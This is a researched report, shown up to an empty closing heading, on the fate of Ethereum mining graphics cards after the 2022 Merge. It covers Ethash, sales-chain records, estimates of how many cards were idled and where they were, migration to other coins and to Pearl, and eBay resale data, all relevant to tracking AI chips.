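# Used graphics cards after the Ethereum Merge, and what became of the records of who holds them

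## What was the Merge, and what is recorded when a graphics card is first sold?

Ethereum is a public computer network that keeps a shared ledger of payments and small programs. Its currency, ether, is the best known after Bitcoin. From July 2015 until September 2022, people maintained the ledger by mining. Their computers made huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and whoever found an answer first added the next batch of transactions and received newly issued ether. Most miners used graphics cards, the same ones people buy to play video games. On 15 September 2022, in a change called the Merge, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no guessing, and the owners of millions of cards lost their main way of earning money from them.

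Many owners then sold their cards. A card that a miner bought in 2021 may now be in a teenager's PC in another country, or in a rack of machines running AI software. Finding out where it is would require a paper trail, a chain of records that lets someone follow a card from its first sale to its present holder. The trail begins with the first-sale record, which is the invoice, order or shipping entry that a seller makes when a new card goes to its first end buyer.

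Some governments want such a trail because AI systems run on closely related hardware. Training a large AI model can take thousands of chips for weeks or months, and customs officers can count chips, unlike software. In October 2022, three weeks after the Merge, the US government began to restrict exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and such a rule is hard to enforce if nobody knows where chips go after their first sale. Researchers who study AI governance hope that a count of chips by owner and location would show who could train a dangerous system or break an international agreement. Others care about electricity use. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, disputed claims that the Merge had immediately cut power use, because part of the mining hardware kept running on other networks. The 2022 export rule covered data-centre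 chips, not gaming cards, so how far the AI concern applies to old mining cards depends on how much AI work they can do.

### The card and the puzzle

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a PC. It carries a graphics chip (a GPU), several gigabytes of dedicated fast memory, and a cooler. While a PC's main processor has a few powerful cores for varied work, a GPU has thousands of simple ones that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Drawing a game scene and guessing answers to a mining puzzle both require this kind of arithmetic.

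Ethereum's documentation, in *Mining algorithms*, describes solving the puzzle by brute force. The miner's computer takes the data of a proposed block of transactions, adds an arbitrary number called a nonce, and scrambles the two with a fixed formula. It tries different nonces until the result falls below a threshold, which wins the miner the block. The network moves the threshold up or down so that blocks arrive at a steady pace however many miners are guessing.

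Bitcoin's puzzle needs almost nothing but calculation, and manufacturers responded with chips that do that one calculation and nothing else. Gaming cards became useless for it. Ethereum's designers wanted to avoid this, so they made their formula, Ethash, depend on memory. The Ethereum Foundation's specification *ethereum.ethash* sets out the steps:

1. The computer derives a seed from the number of blocks so far and expands it into a cache, which was about 16 megabytes at the start.
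2. From the cache it generates a much larger table. The table began at 1 gibibyte (GiB, slightly more than a gigabyte) and grew by 8 mebibytes every 30,000 blocks.
3. For every guess it reads 64 slices of the table, 128 bytes each. The result of one read determines where the next one falls, so the computer cannot fetch them all in advance.
4. Anyone checking a winning answer can rebuild the few slices concerned from the small cache, and does not need the table.

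Each guess therefore moves 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a top gaming card of the time, made about 120 million guesses a second (120 MH/s) on the almost identical puzzle of a sister network, Ethereum Classic. That requires reading about 980 gigabytes per second. Nvidia rates the card's memory at 936 gigabytes per second, and the testers had tuned theirs for this sort of load, so the memory was running at full capacity and faster arithmetic would have added almost no speed. A firm designing a special Ethash chip would have had to buy much the same memory as everybody else. A few firms did build such chips, but Kiffer and colleagues note that machines using them never became prominent on Ethereum.

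The growing table also limited which cards miners could use. By the time of the Merge the chain had passed 15.5 million blocks, which under the growth rule gives a table of about 5 GiB. Cards with 4 gigabytes of memory had become too small around the end of 2020. The cards still in use were mostly mid-range and expensive gaming cards with 6 gigabytes or more, which electronics shops sold to anyone.

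### What changed on 15 September 2022

Under the new system, proof of stake, validators add the blocks. Each validator deposits 32 ether, worth roughly $50,600 that day, and can do the work on an ordinary computer. *Dagger-Hashimoto*, part of Ethereum's documentation, states that mining stopped completely on that date. There was no phase-out, so a miner whose cards were earning ether on the 14th had to find another use for them on the 15th.

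The computer-hardware site Tom's Hardware, in *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022), calculated how the Merge changed the profit from mining with an RTX 3090. Before the Merge, the card earned about $2.80 a day before electricity costs. Afterwards, the testers ran it on NiceHash, mining software that picks the best-paying puzzle available, and it earned about $0.65. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, daily electricity cost about $0.80 for the card, which drew 330 watts, and $0.96 for the whole PC, which drew 400 watts. Assuming the PC used the same amount of power before the Merge, a daily profit of about $1.84 had become a loss of $0.31.

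Ten cents is a low price for electricity, and the result depends heavily on that price. When the machine earned $2.80 a day, it covered its power bill at any price up to about $0.29 per kilowatt-hour. When it earned $0.65 a day, it did so only below about $0.07, which a mining farm beside a hydroelectric dam might pay but a household almost never does.

Mining smaller coins could still be profitable for a short time. The site estimated that someone who mined a coin called Ergo directly, with the card turned down to 260 watts, might still have netted $0.70 a day. But small coins pay out a roughly fixed amount, and each new miner makes the puzzle harder for the rest. Guessing power on Ethereum Classic doubled within hours of the Merge. A day later Tom's Hardware, in *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge* (2022), checked 21 current cards and found five that still earned more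 than their electricity cost, the best of them by six cents a day. The RTX 3090, one of the five, made four cents a day after electricity, so at its eBay price of $897 it would have needed 61 years to pay for itself. By 18 September almost no card was profitable.

Kiffer and colleagues followed the surviving networks for more than five months and found that the dollar reward for a fixed amount of guessing settled 87.7% below what Ethereum had paid. The RTX 3090's drop from $2.80 to $0.65 was a fall of 77%, but that was on the first day, before the crowding had its full effect.

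### From chip designer to first buyer

Nvidia designed the RTX 3090 but owns no chip factory. Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes the route its products take. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung make the silicon wafers, and subcontractors assemble, package and test the chips. Nvidia checks them and ships them from third-party warehouses in Hong Kong, Israel and the United States. Many go to board makers, which build finished cards around the chips, generally to Nvidia's design kit and test specifications. The board makers sell to distributors, retailers and PC builders. Nvidia sells some products directly to consumers, but most pass through these partners, so a typical gaming card, or the chip on it, changes hands four times before it is first used.

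Every one of those sales leaves a record of some kind. Practice differs from firm to firm, but the ordinary habits of the trade look like this:

| Who | What they normally record | What they normally do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chip model, quantity, which board maker received it | Which shop or person ends up with the card |
| Board maker | A serial number for each card, the trade customer, later warranty claims | The end buyer, unless that person registers the card |
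| Distributor | Invoices and quantities for each retailer | The end buyer |
| Retailer | Date, price, payment; name and delivery address for online orders | What the card is for, and where it goes next |
| First buyer | A receipt, useful for the warranty | Anything after they sell it |

Nobody in the table records who later owns the card, where it runs or what it is used for. The closest record is the delivery address, which shows only where a parcel went on one day. The records are also held by separate companies in separate countries. To trace a chip to a person, an investigator would need the board maker's serial numbers, the distributor's invoices and the retailer's order book. All three firms would need to have kept these records and agree to hand them over.

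Nvidia closely tracks the quantities sold through its sales channel. In 2015 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "we monitor sellout in the channel literally every day", sellout being the purchases that customers make from Nvidia's partners. The remark appears in an investors' complaint recounted in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states. A daily sellout figure can count the cards sold without identifying the customers.

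The same complaint describes the one rule Nvidia did make about where gaming cards may run. From January 2018, the licence for its GeForce software (GeForce is the gaming brand) barred use in data centres except for cryptocurrency mining, so running a warehouse full of mining cards did not break the rule. A licence term is also only a promise by the user, and it creates no record of where the user put the card.

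### The trail before any resale

Many miners bought their cards at retail, one or a few at a time, and left the same kind of receipt as gamers. During the shortages of 2020 to 2022, others bought from scalpers, who bought up scarce cards to resell at a markup. The retailer's records for those cards show the scalper's name and address instead of the miner's. Large farms could also buy in bulk from board makers. These sales leave a better record, with an invoice to a company and perhaps a list of serial numbers, but it stays in the seller's private files, and the address may be that of an office or a trading firm rather than the site where the cards ran.

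It is unclear how many cards went each way. When miners' demand came up at an investor conference, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company knew little about what buyers do with the cards, and Nvidia was checking rumours with its channel partners, as Wccftech reported in *NVIDIA On Crypto Mining Demand*.

During 2017 the price of ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose too, by 52% year on year in one quarter and 25% in the next, and investors wanted to know how much of that growth came from miners. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, concluded in its order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (6 May 2022) that mining had been a significant factor and that Nvidia should have disclosed this in its reports for those two quarters. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

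The SEC found that Nvidia "could not track when and which specific Gaming GPUs" miners had bought. The company's staff made estimates based on various assumptions, and salespeople, particularly in China, passed on what they believed about their customers. Nvidia did make one line of processors, known as CMP, solely for mining. It marketed them to large mining operations and reported their sales separately, so any CMP card can be identified as first sold for mining. According to the investors, miners still bought ordinary gaming cards in enormous numbers.

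The SEC's finding concerns 2017, five years before the Merge, but Nvidia's own statements suggest that it had not learned more about mining demand by the time of the Merge. In its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, which covers the last full quarter before the Merge, the company reported "limited visibility" into how far mining affected demand for its chips. In its next annual report, it called the effect, past or present, difficult to estimate "with any reasonable degree of precision".

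Nvidia had a motive to understate what it knew about sales to miners, since shareholders were suing over how much it knew. In August 2017 Huang spoke of "small miners that buy GeForces here and there", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order in *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026). The shareholders allege that almost two-thirds of the company's mining revenue came from gaming cards. The court let them proceed as a class in March 2026, and in May the appeals court refused to hear Nvidia's challenge, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case (2026). These rulings did not settle whether the allegations are true. Even if they are, and Nvidia knew the miners' share of its sales quite well, that figure would not help anyone find a particular card.

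The industry also had reason to expect resale. According to the investors' complaint, when Bitcoin's price fell by more than 70% around 2014, miners sold used cards made by AMD, Nvidia's main rival, at steep discounts, and AMD's sales of new cards suffered. Nvidia warned shareholders in its 2023 annual report that the Merge might "create increased aftermarket sales of our GPUs", push down retail prices and reduce demand for new cards. It added that people may resell new and previously sold products online or on the unauthorised "gray market", and that this makes demand hard to forecast.

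Risk warnings like this one list things that could go wrong, and companies draft them broadly. This one appeared months after the Merge, when used cards were already on sale, and it contains no estimate of how many. Nvidia did say that its forecasts rest on "estimates provided by various downstream parties". Those parties are the partners, distributors and retailers who handle new cards, and a miner can sell a used card to a stranger without involving any of them.

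## How many cards lost their use, and where were they?

No company or public body counted the graphics cards that were mining ether when the Merge came. The best clue is the network's hashrate, the number of guesses all miners together made each second. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2022) explains how to work it out from the public ledger. Blocks arrived about every 13 seconds, so the difficulty of the mining puzzle on a given day shows how fast the miners were guessing. Two websites that publish the hashrate differed by 5 to 8% in the later years. Kiffer and colleagues give 873.93 trillion guesses a second (TH/s) for 7 September 2022, eight days before the Merge.

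### Dividing the hashrate by a card

The number of cards is 874 TH/s divided by the speed of an average card, which nobody knows exactly. The RTX 3090 was among the fastest at 120 MH/s, and older mid-range cards ran at about a quarter of that speed.

Some of the hashrate also came from specialised machines made by firms such as Innosilicon and Linzhi. Their share has to be subtracted from the total, but the figures for it are guesses by people in the trade. In *What will happen to miners after the Ethereum merge?* (Kassab, 2022), D'Aria, the head of the used-card dealer Bitpro, put it at 10%, and Michael Carter, a mining consultant, at 20 to 30%. The table gives the number of graphics cards, in millions, for three average speeds and three shares of specialised machines.

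| Average card | No specialised machines | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MH/s | 14.6 | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| 45 MH/s | 19.4 | 17.5 | 13.6 |
| 30 MH/s | 29.1 | 26.2 | 20.4 |

McDonald's data help to choose between the rows. He gathered thousands of speed tests miners had posted online. The median card drew 109 watts, and by the time of the Merge the typical tested card made 0.48 MH/s per watt, which gives about 52 MH/s per card. But people mostly test new and popular cards, and he suspected that miners were running plenty of old ones.

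To check, he looked at Nanopool, a mining pool (a group of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards). Miners name their own computers, and a few thousand had included the hardware in the name, as in "rig5ubuntu1080*6". Those computers averaged 0.38 MH/s per watt in late 2021, weighted by hashrate. Statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining computers, gave 0.34. *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022) reports a more recent figure that Luxor, a company that ran an Ethereum pool, drew from its own business. That figure was 2.55 joules per million guesses, or 0.39 MH/s per watt. At 109 watts a card, these three figures imply average speeds of 37 to 43 MH/s and a total of 20 to 24 million cards, before subtracting any specialised machines.

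One of McDonald's observations suggests a lower count. Many Nanopool computers ran at around 550 MH/s, and he thinks they had six cards each. That would be about 92 MH/s per card, close to the top of the range, and a network made entirely of such cards would have needed fewer than 10 million. But a dozen slower cards could produce the same speed, and the pool's data don't show how many cards each computer had.

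Probably 15 to 20 million graphics cards lost their use, though 12 million or 24 million would not be surprising. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a blog post from two days after the Merge, gives roughly 20 million without showing a calculation.

### Electricity gives the same answer for a bad reason

McDonald set out to estimate Ethereum's power use. He divided the hashrate by the efficiency of the cards, then added the power lost or used elsewhere: 10% in the computer's power supply, 3% for its other parts, 10% for cooling and lighting, and 6% on the grid. His estimate peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6.

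Running his calculation backwards gives about 23 million cards. Excluding losses, the cards drew 3.3 × 0.90 ÷ (1.03 × 1.10 × 1.06) = 2.47 gigawatts, at 109 watts each.

This isn't an independent check, because McDonald calculated his gigawatts from the hashrate rather than from metered electricity use. Dividing them by watts per card therefore amounts to dividing the hashrate by an average card's hashrate again. The answer is higher partly because the hashrate was about a fifth higher in May than in September. Neumueller's *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* quotes McDonald's estimate for the day before the Merge as 21.42 terawatt-hours a year, or a steady 2.45 gigawatts. The same steps then give just under 17 million cards, the same as dividing 874 TH/s by 52 MH/s per card.

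The 109-watt figure is also uncertain. It is the median of the posted tests, which may differ from the average for cards in use, and McDonald notes that cards' own power readings can be 15% too low. If the average card drew 130 watts at the same efficiency, the September figure would fall to about 14 million.

Neumueller's team at Cambridge built its own model of Ethereum mining and estimated 21.41 terawatt-hours, almost exactly McDonald's figure. The website Digiconomist estimated 77.77 terawatt-hours. McDonald explains that Digiconomist starts from miners' income and assumes they spend 60% of it on costs. Its figure would mean about 61 million cards were running at 14 MH/s each, which is too slow to be believable.

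### What miners spent, and what the cards were worth

Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards in the 18 months to early 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided this by $1,056, the average price of a desktop card in 2021, and got 14.2 million cards. The article concluded that miners had taken about 10% of supply.

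The 10% figure is misleading because the article doubled the total to include laptop chips. Manufacturers shipped about 73.55 million desktop cards in that period, and 14.2 million is 19% of them. Some miners used gaming laptops, but the mining farms that people blamed for the shortage ran on desktop cards. Many of the 73.55 million were cheap cards that miners did not want, so miners' share of the cards worth mining with must have been well above a fifth. Kiffer and colleagues repeat the estimate as "at least 10%" of all the graphics chips produced.

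Bitpro's $15 billion total looks high, unless most miners paid more for their cards than Hut 8, a Canadian mining company. McDonald notes that Hut 8 paid $30 million in 2021 for new cards with a combined 1.6 TH/s, or $18.75 per MH/s. At that price, $15 billion buys 800 TH/s, nearly the whole network of September 2022, even though part of that network was specialised machines and cards from before the boom. People buying one card at a time in a shortage probably did pay more than Hut 8.

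McDonald used the same price to estimate the hashrate of Nvidia's mining-only CMP cards, the one product line that Nvidia could identify as mining hardware. Nvidia had reported $526 million in CMP sales, which would buy about 28 TH/s, or 3% of the network.

Cibean's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards* describes Bitpro as a company that buys and refurbishes mining hardware, so it stood to gain if miners sold early and cheaply. D'Aria told The Block that some people accused Bitpro of spreading gloom to make miners sell (*What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?*, 2022). His pessimism about mining income turned out to be justified. He also told The Block that he had used the hashrate to estimate the value of miners' cards at $10 to $20 billion. If he reached the $15 billion figure the same way, it adds no evidence about the number of cards beyond the hashrate.

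Other valuations were lower:

- Luxor's estimates ran from $7.19 billion to about $8 billion. Harper, in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, gives the lowest figure.
- Ki Young Ju, head of the data company CryptoQuant, cited $8.1 billion, according to the news site cryptonewz, alongside the higher hashrate of May 2022.

Luxor's $7.19 billion comes to $8.23 per MH/s, close to the $7.64 from Ju's figure. An RTX 3090 sold for $897 on eBay just after the Merge, or about $7.50 per MH/s. These are second-hand values, while the $15 billion is what miners paid when the cards were new. Harper found that prices of three popular models fell by about 60% in the year to August 2022, which accounts for most of the gap between the $15 billion and the two lower estimates.

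Harper also says that mining cards made up 30% of the graphics card market, but this figure is unreliable. Harper divides the value of all the cards miners owned ($7.19 billion) by one year of sales ($23.9 billion). The sales figure is also low, since analysts cited by Tom's Hardware put desktop cards alone at $51.8 billion in 2021.

### Who ran them

Bloomberg Businessweek's *When the Mines Close* (2022) reported that as many as a million people could lose earnings. With 15 to 20 million cards, that would average 15 to 20 per person, but the number varied enormously between miners. On Nanopool, nearly a third of the computers ran below 100 MH/s and probably had a single card. These computers supplied only 3% of the pool's hashrate, while those above 350 MH/s, which must have had several cards each, supplied 74%.

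A computer with six cards could stand in a garage or among a thousand others in a warehouse. The Block wrote that small and individual miners still made up most of the network. Companies that publish accounts held very little of it. Hive, another Canadian firm, had 6.5 TH/s and Hut 8 had 1.6 TH/s, together less than 1% of Ethereum's hashrate. Almost none of the other cards were covered by a company report where an outsider could look up their location.

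### Guessing a location from a block

An Ethereum block does not include the miner's location, but it has a spare field called extraData where the pool that submits the block can write text of its choice. Some pools wrote the name of the server that had received the winning answer, such as "ethermine-europe-west3". Miners usually connect to a nearby server to save time, so McDonald used the server's region as a hint about the miner's. He could assign a region to 42% of all blocks this way.

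For another 48% of blocks, McDonald knew only which pool had submitted them, so he assigned them according to where that pool's miners seemed to be. Much of the evidence for this came from an experiment by Silva and colleagues, who ran computers in Portugal, the Czech Republic, Taiwan and the United States and recorded which one received each new block first. The computers in Portugal or the Czech Republic were the first to receive 94% of Nanopool's blocks, so McDonald treated the pool as 94% European. For some other pools, he used the languages on their websites. That left 10% of blocks with no location.

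The resulting map shows the locations of servers and pools, which may differ from those of the cards. McDonald found hundreds of mining computers for rent that were supposedly in Germany, where electricity cost 50% more than the European average. He suspected their owners were routing the connection through Germany from another country. The map also became outdated. After China tightened its rules in September 2021, the mining pool F2Pool's share of the hashrate rose from about 8% to nearly 25%. McDonald thought large farms leaving China might be the reason, but he could not tell where they had gone.

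McDonald also tried to locate miners through internet address lookups. Before a computer can connect to a pool, it must look up the pool's numerical address on a directory server, and some of these servers keep logs. In May 2021, McDonald checked one such service's logs for requests involving 46 pool servers. About 40% of the requests came from China, 15% from the United States, 4% from Brazil, and 3% each from Indonesia and Russia. Shares of requests may differ from shares of cards, because a farm with a thousand cards may send one request and store the answer, and because the service is more popular in some countries than in others. The data also predate the Merge by 16 months.

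Cambridge later made its own map. Neumüller (the same researcher, whose name Cambridge spells both ways) found that Europe had about 35% of Ethereum mining between September 2019 and January 2022, and North America about 12%. Asia's share was roughly half until late 2020 and then fell, especially after China banned mining in 2021. The share of blocks he could not place rose at the same time, so some of Asia's apparent decline may reflect miners moving to pools that gave no location. Like McDonald's, his method relies on the extraData field and on Silva and colleagues' experiment, so it has the same weaknesses.

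China's mining ban gives a rough check on how many cards were there. Neumueller reports that Ethereum's hashrate fell by 25.5% in 2021, from 611 to 455 TH/s, while Bitcoin's fell by 71%. At 45 MH/s a card, the Ethereum drop equals about 3.5 million cards being switched off. Some may have been outside China, because mining income also fell sharply that June. The hashrate returned to its earlier level before the end of the year, but it is unclear how much of the recovery came from cards moved abroad and how much from new ones.

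If there were 17 million cards, and the Cambridge averages still held in September 2022, about six million were in Europe and two million in North America. The other nine million were in Asia or in unknown places. These numbers could easily be wrong by millions.

### How much mining moved to other coins

After the Merge, miners could switch their cards to another coin within minutes. To measure how many did, Kiffer and colleagues searched the hundred largest mined coins for those whose hashrate visibly jumped around 15 September. They also included EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair, two new networks that had split off from Ethereum so that mining could continue.

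The coins use different puzzles, so their hashrates are not directly comparable. A card makes about twice as many guesses per second on Ergo as on Ethereum, and about half as many on Ravencoin. The researchers worked out these ratios for 12 popular cards and used them to convert each coin's hashrate increase into the equivalent Ethereum hashrate. All figures are in TH/s.

| Coin | 7 September | 15 September | Minimum increase, in Ethereum's terms |
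|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 49.67 | 307.99 | 226.60 |
| Ergo | 26.13 | 149.39 | 50.31 |
| EthereumPoW | – | 46.16 | 46.16 |
| Ravencoin | 3.83 | 18.82 | 21.72 |
| Ethereum Fair | – | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| All other coins found | | | 7.41 |

The increases total 358 TH/s, or 41% of Ethereum's hashrate. The spike lasted a few days. The decline then slowed, and by 1 March 2023 about 12% of Ethereum's old hashrate was still on the five networks in the table.

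Both percentages are lower bounds, for two reasons. First, the researchers assumed that each coin attracted the cards best suited to its puzzle, so fewer cards were needed to explain each increase. Assuming the median card instead gives 48% at the peak and 14% in March. Second, they missed any coin whose increase was too small to notice, and after the first days they followed only the five main networks.

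Some people in the industry had predicted the outcome quite well. Harper and Erick Vera calculated that three other coins could take 139 TH/s, about 16% of Ethereum's hashrate, before an average miner paying $0.06 per kilowatt-hour stopped making money. The pool f2pool (2022) estimated 20% the day after the Merge. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, had given The Block an estimate of about 100 TH/s, the closest of the three to what Kiffer and colleagues found in March.

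Some early estimates were less accurate. Merritt, Waters and colleagues wrote in *Coin Metrics' State of the Network* (2022) that about 25% of Ethereum's hashrate had switched to Ethereum Classic, which had jumped to over 200 TH/s. But Ethereum Classic already had about 50 TH/s, so on their numbers the increase was nearer 18% of Ethereum's hashrate. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) reported Ethan Vera's estimate, on the evening of the Merge, that 20 to 30% of miners had shut down. But Kiffer and colleagues could not find about half of Ethereum's hashrate on any other coin, even at the peak.

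Some people were still mining in March, even though the reward for the same work was 87.7% lower than before the Merge. Kiffer and colleagues found miners on forums who were betting that their coins would rise in price, who used the cards to heat their homes, or who believed in mining.

### Why the other 88% are not 88% sold

Up to 88% of the hashrate had left the networks that the researchers followed, but this doesn't mean that miners sold 88% of the cards, because a card can leave a network without changing hands. One miner told The Block that he would switch his machines off and keep them if mining became unprofitable, because everyone else would be selling too. Another planned to wait for a better market. People who had mined on a gaming PC could go back to playing games. Hut 8 and Hive kept their cards and turned to AI and other computing work.

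Other owners had sold before the Merge. Ethereum's hashrate fell by nearly 19% between its peak in May and early September, and Harper knew of many miners who sold over the summer. At 45 MH/s a card, that drop equals more than four million cards, none of which are counted in the 874 TH/s. The 12% can also include cards that were sold, since a buyer can mine too.

Specialised machines also make it harder to estimate how many graphics cards were still mining. These machines can only mine Ethereum Classic and the Ethereum offshoots, so Kassab expected owners to throw them away if that stopped being profitable. They are more efficient than most graphics cards, so they should have been among the last to shut down. If D'Aria's 10% figure is right, they supplied about 87 TH/s before the Merge. The total hashrate still running in March 2023 was about 105 TH/s, so they could have supplied most of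 it. The number of graphics cards still mining might then have been anywhere from under half a million to a little over two million.

### Pearl brings some cards back

A card that stopped mining in 2022 can start again if a new coin pays enough. This happened in 2026 with Pearl, a coin mined by multiplying large tables of numbers, the same arithmetic AI systems use. Its promoters say mining it does useful AI work. Basu (2026) found in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* that the network accepts random numbers and that the main mining program appears to contain no AI software.

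Basu estimated that Pearl's hashrate equaled that of about 320,000 RTX 3090s drawing 112 megawatts. That number is under 3% of the cards that lost their use in the Merge. It measures hashrate, although Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, presents it as a count of cards. Basu also sorted 8,012 computers from one pool by speed, treating each as a single card. About 35% were in the class of the RTX 3090, and 25% were in slower classes typical of the RTX 3060 to 3070, which date from the Ethereum boom. Most of the rest were faster and newer. If the whole network had this mix, it would contain only about 130,000 to 220,000 cards.

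Even that is uncertain. Based on the speeds in Basu's classes, the 8,012 computers supplied only about a twentieth of the network's mining power, and they all belonged to the pool's 15 largest miners. Basu also warns that a fast card running slowly looks the same as a slower model. The data don't show whether a particular RTX 3090 ever mined ether.

Pearl did pay enough to bring old cards back. By Basu's figures, an RTX 3090 earned about $4.75 a day before electricity in June 2026, compared with $2.80 from ether just before the Merge. Someone renting the card for $0.20 an hour would only have broken even, but an owner paying $0.10 per kilowatt-hour would have kept nearly $4 a day. In the two weeks after a popular mining program came out in May, the typical rent for an RTX 3090 on the marketplace vast.ai rose from about $0.15 to $0.28 an hour. Basu thinks miners caused much of the rise, though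 demand from AI users was also growing.

The coin was worth $0.76 when Basu made these calculations. By 7 November it had reached $1.79, according to EconoTimes' *Pearl Leads Listed Crypto Gainers With an 8.45% Rise to $1.79* (2026). A higher price normally attracts more miners, so the number of cards on Pearl has probably changed since June.

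## Did the cards flood eBay?

Right after the Merge, the hardware editor Jarred Walton put the number of mining cards at about 20 million in Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*. He found it hard to imagine that "a good chunk" of them would not be sold in the next month or two. Walton had been tracking graphics card sales on eBay since early 2021, and his figures show that sales jumped within days of the Merge. But even in the busiest month, the number sold was only about a thousandth of the number of cards that had lost their use.

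### How Tom's Hardware counted sales

The method came from Michael Driscoll, who had written a program to track what scalpers were earning on scarce processors, graphics cards and game consoles. The program collected records of completed sales, which eBay lets visitors look up. For Tom's Hardware's *eBay Pricing for All GPUs Continues to Rise Due to Mining (Updated)* (2021), Walton ran Driscoll's code and removed junk listings, such as those offering only an empty box or a picture of a card. The site later published monthly tables of each model's average price and number sold, and collected them in *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023).

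The tables cover just under 40 models from the two latest generations (Nvidia's RTX 30, RTX 20 and GTX 16 series, and AMD's RX 6000 and RX 5000 series). They leave out the many older cards that miners owned, such as the GTX 1080, and Nvidia's mining-only CMP cards, which some miners also owned. They also give no breakdown by country. Walton used "cards" and "listings sold" interchangeably, so a miner who sold ten cards in one lot may count as a single sale.

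Other problems make the figures too high. Some junk listings probably got through the filter, and Tom's Hardware warned that buyers and sellers sometimes cancel sales that eBay has recorded. The tables also don't separate used cards from new ones, or mining cards from those used only for gaming.

### Sales from June to November 2022

The table below shows the average price and the number sold for five models that were popular with miners. The bottom rows add up the sales of all the models Walton tracked, except Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 4080 and Intel's Arc cards. Those went on sale too late to have mined much ether.

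| Model | June | July | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,098 (885) | $1,057 (828) | $957 (772) | $834 (1,121) | $812 (1,789) | $871 (1,672) |
| RTX 3080 | $728 (1,134) | $696 (1,186) | $665 (1,066) | $585 (1,520) | $562 (2,038) | $594 (2,137) |
| RTX 3070 | $518 (1,472) | $488 (1,459) | $463 (1,284) | $409 (1,856) | $376 (2,278) | $390 (2,317) |
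| RTX 3060 Ti | $461 (1,324) | $437 (1,428) | $424 (1,253) | $355 (1,611) | $320 (1,989) | $325 (2,128) |
| RX 5700 XT | $314 (725) | $276 (856) | $276 (802) | $206 (766) | $177 (741) | $167 (793) |
| All tracked models, sales | 12,313 | 13,163 | 12,169 | 15,323 | 18,488 | 19,178 |
| Sales per day | 410 | 425 | 393 | 511 | 596 | 639 |

Monthly sales rose by 58% between August and November. Walton also published separate figures for the first 14 days of September, when eBay sold 5,279 tracked cards, or 377 a day. In the remaining 16 days it sold 10,044, or 628 a day. So sales rose almost immediately after the Merge, then stayed near 600 a day until the end of the year.

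Sales of cards with 4 gigabytes of memory suggest that the increase was not just the usual rush before Christmas. Such cards had lacked the memory to mine ether since about the end of 2020, so the Merge gave their owners no reason to sell. Five models in the tables normally have 4 gigabytes: the GTX 1650 and 1650 Super, the RX 6400 and 6500 XT, and one version of the RX 5500 XT. Their combined sales were 464 in August and 469 in November, while sales of all the other models rose by 60%, from 11,705 to 18,709.

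This comparison isn't perfect. Nvidia announced its RTX 40 series on 20 September, five days after the Merge, and some gamers must have sold an RTX 3080 or 3090 to pay for a new card. Few of them would have been selling a 4-gigabyte card. The RX 5700 XT also doesn't fit the pattern. It was one of the best mining cards of its generation, but no more of them sold on eBay in November than in August, even though the price had dropped by 40%. Many buyers may have avoided it because they worried about wear from mining. Walton wrote in Tom's Hardware that he could almost recommend the card if buyers could be sure it had not been mining around the clock for years.

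More of the tracked cards sold on eBay in October 2021 (23,730) and November 2021 (20,220) than in any month after the Merge. But Tom's Hardware noted at the time that most of the sellers were reselling cards they had bought elsewhere to profit from the shortage. Many of the buyers were probably miners.

That trade shrank as prices fell. In February 2022 an RTX 3060 sold for $636 on average, and eBay kept about 14% of that, so a scalper who had paid $600 lost about $53. As scalpers left, used cards probably made up a growing share of the sales. By July Walton was advising readers of Tom's Hardware to assume that any card with 6 gigabytes or more had been used for mining over the past year. The summer totals, though low, may therefore already include many mining cards.

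### A thousandth of the stock each month

The Merge left about 15 to 20 million graphics cards without a use. The 19,178 sales in November equal 0.10% to 0.13% of that number. At that rate, selling them all would take 65 to 87 years.

November's sales also include cards that eBay would have sold without the Merge. eBay sold about 405 tracked cards a day from 1 June to 14 September, and about 600 a day from 15 September to the end of January 2023. Over those 139 days, the difference adds up to roughly 27,000 cards, less than 0.2% of the stock.

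A more generous calculation counts every tracked sale from April 2022, when Tom's Hardware thought miners were starting to sell, until January 2023, or about 156,000 cards. Even if all of them had mined ether, and the tables included only one in ten of the mining cards sold on eBay, the total would be about 1.6 million, which would still leave most of the stock unaccounted for.

The figures are so small mainly because eBay handles only a small fraction of the graphics card trade. During the boom, manufacturers shipped about four million desktop cards a month, while tracked eBay sales stayed below 24,000 in every month tabulated here. In August 2021, Nvidia sent 17,000 of its own-brand cards to the American chain Best Buy, where they sold out immediately. Buyers could resell them at a large profit, but Walton estimated in Tom's Hardware that only about 6% of the shipment had reached eBay,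 based on a rise in sales of own-brand cards there from 868 in one two-week period to 1,915 in the next.

### What moved the prices

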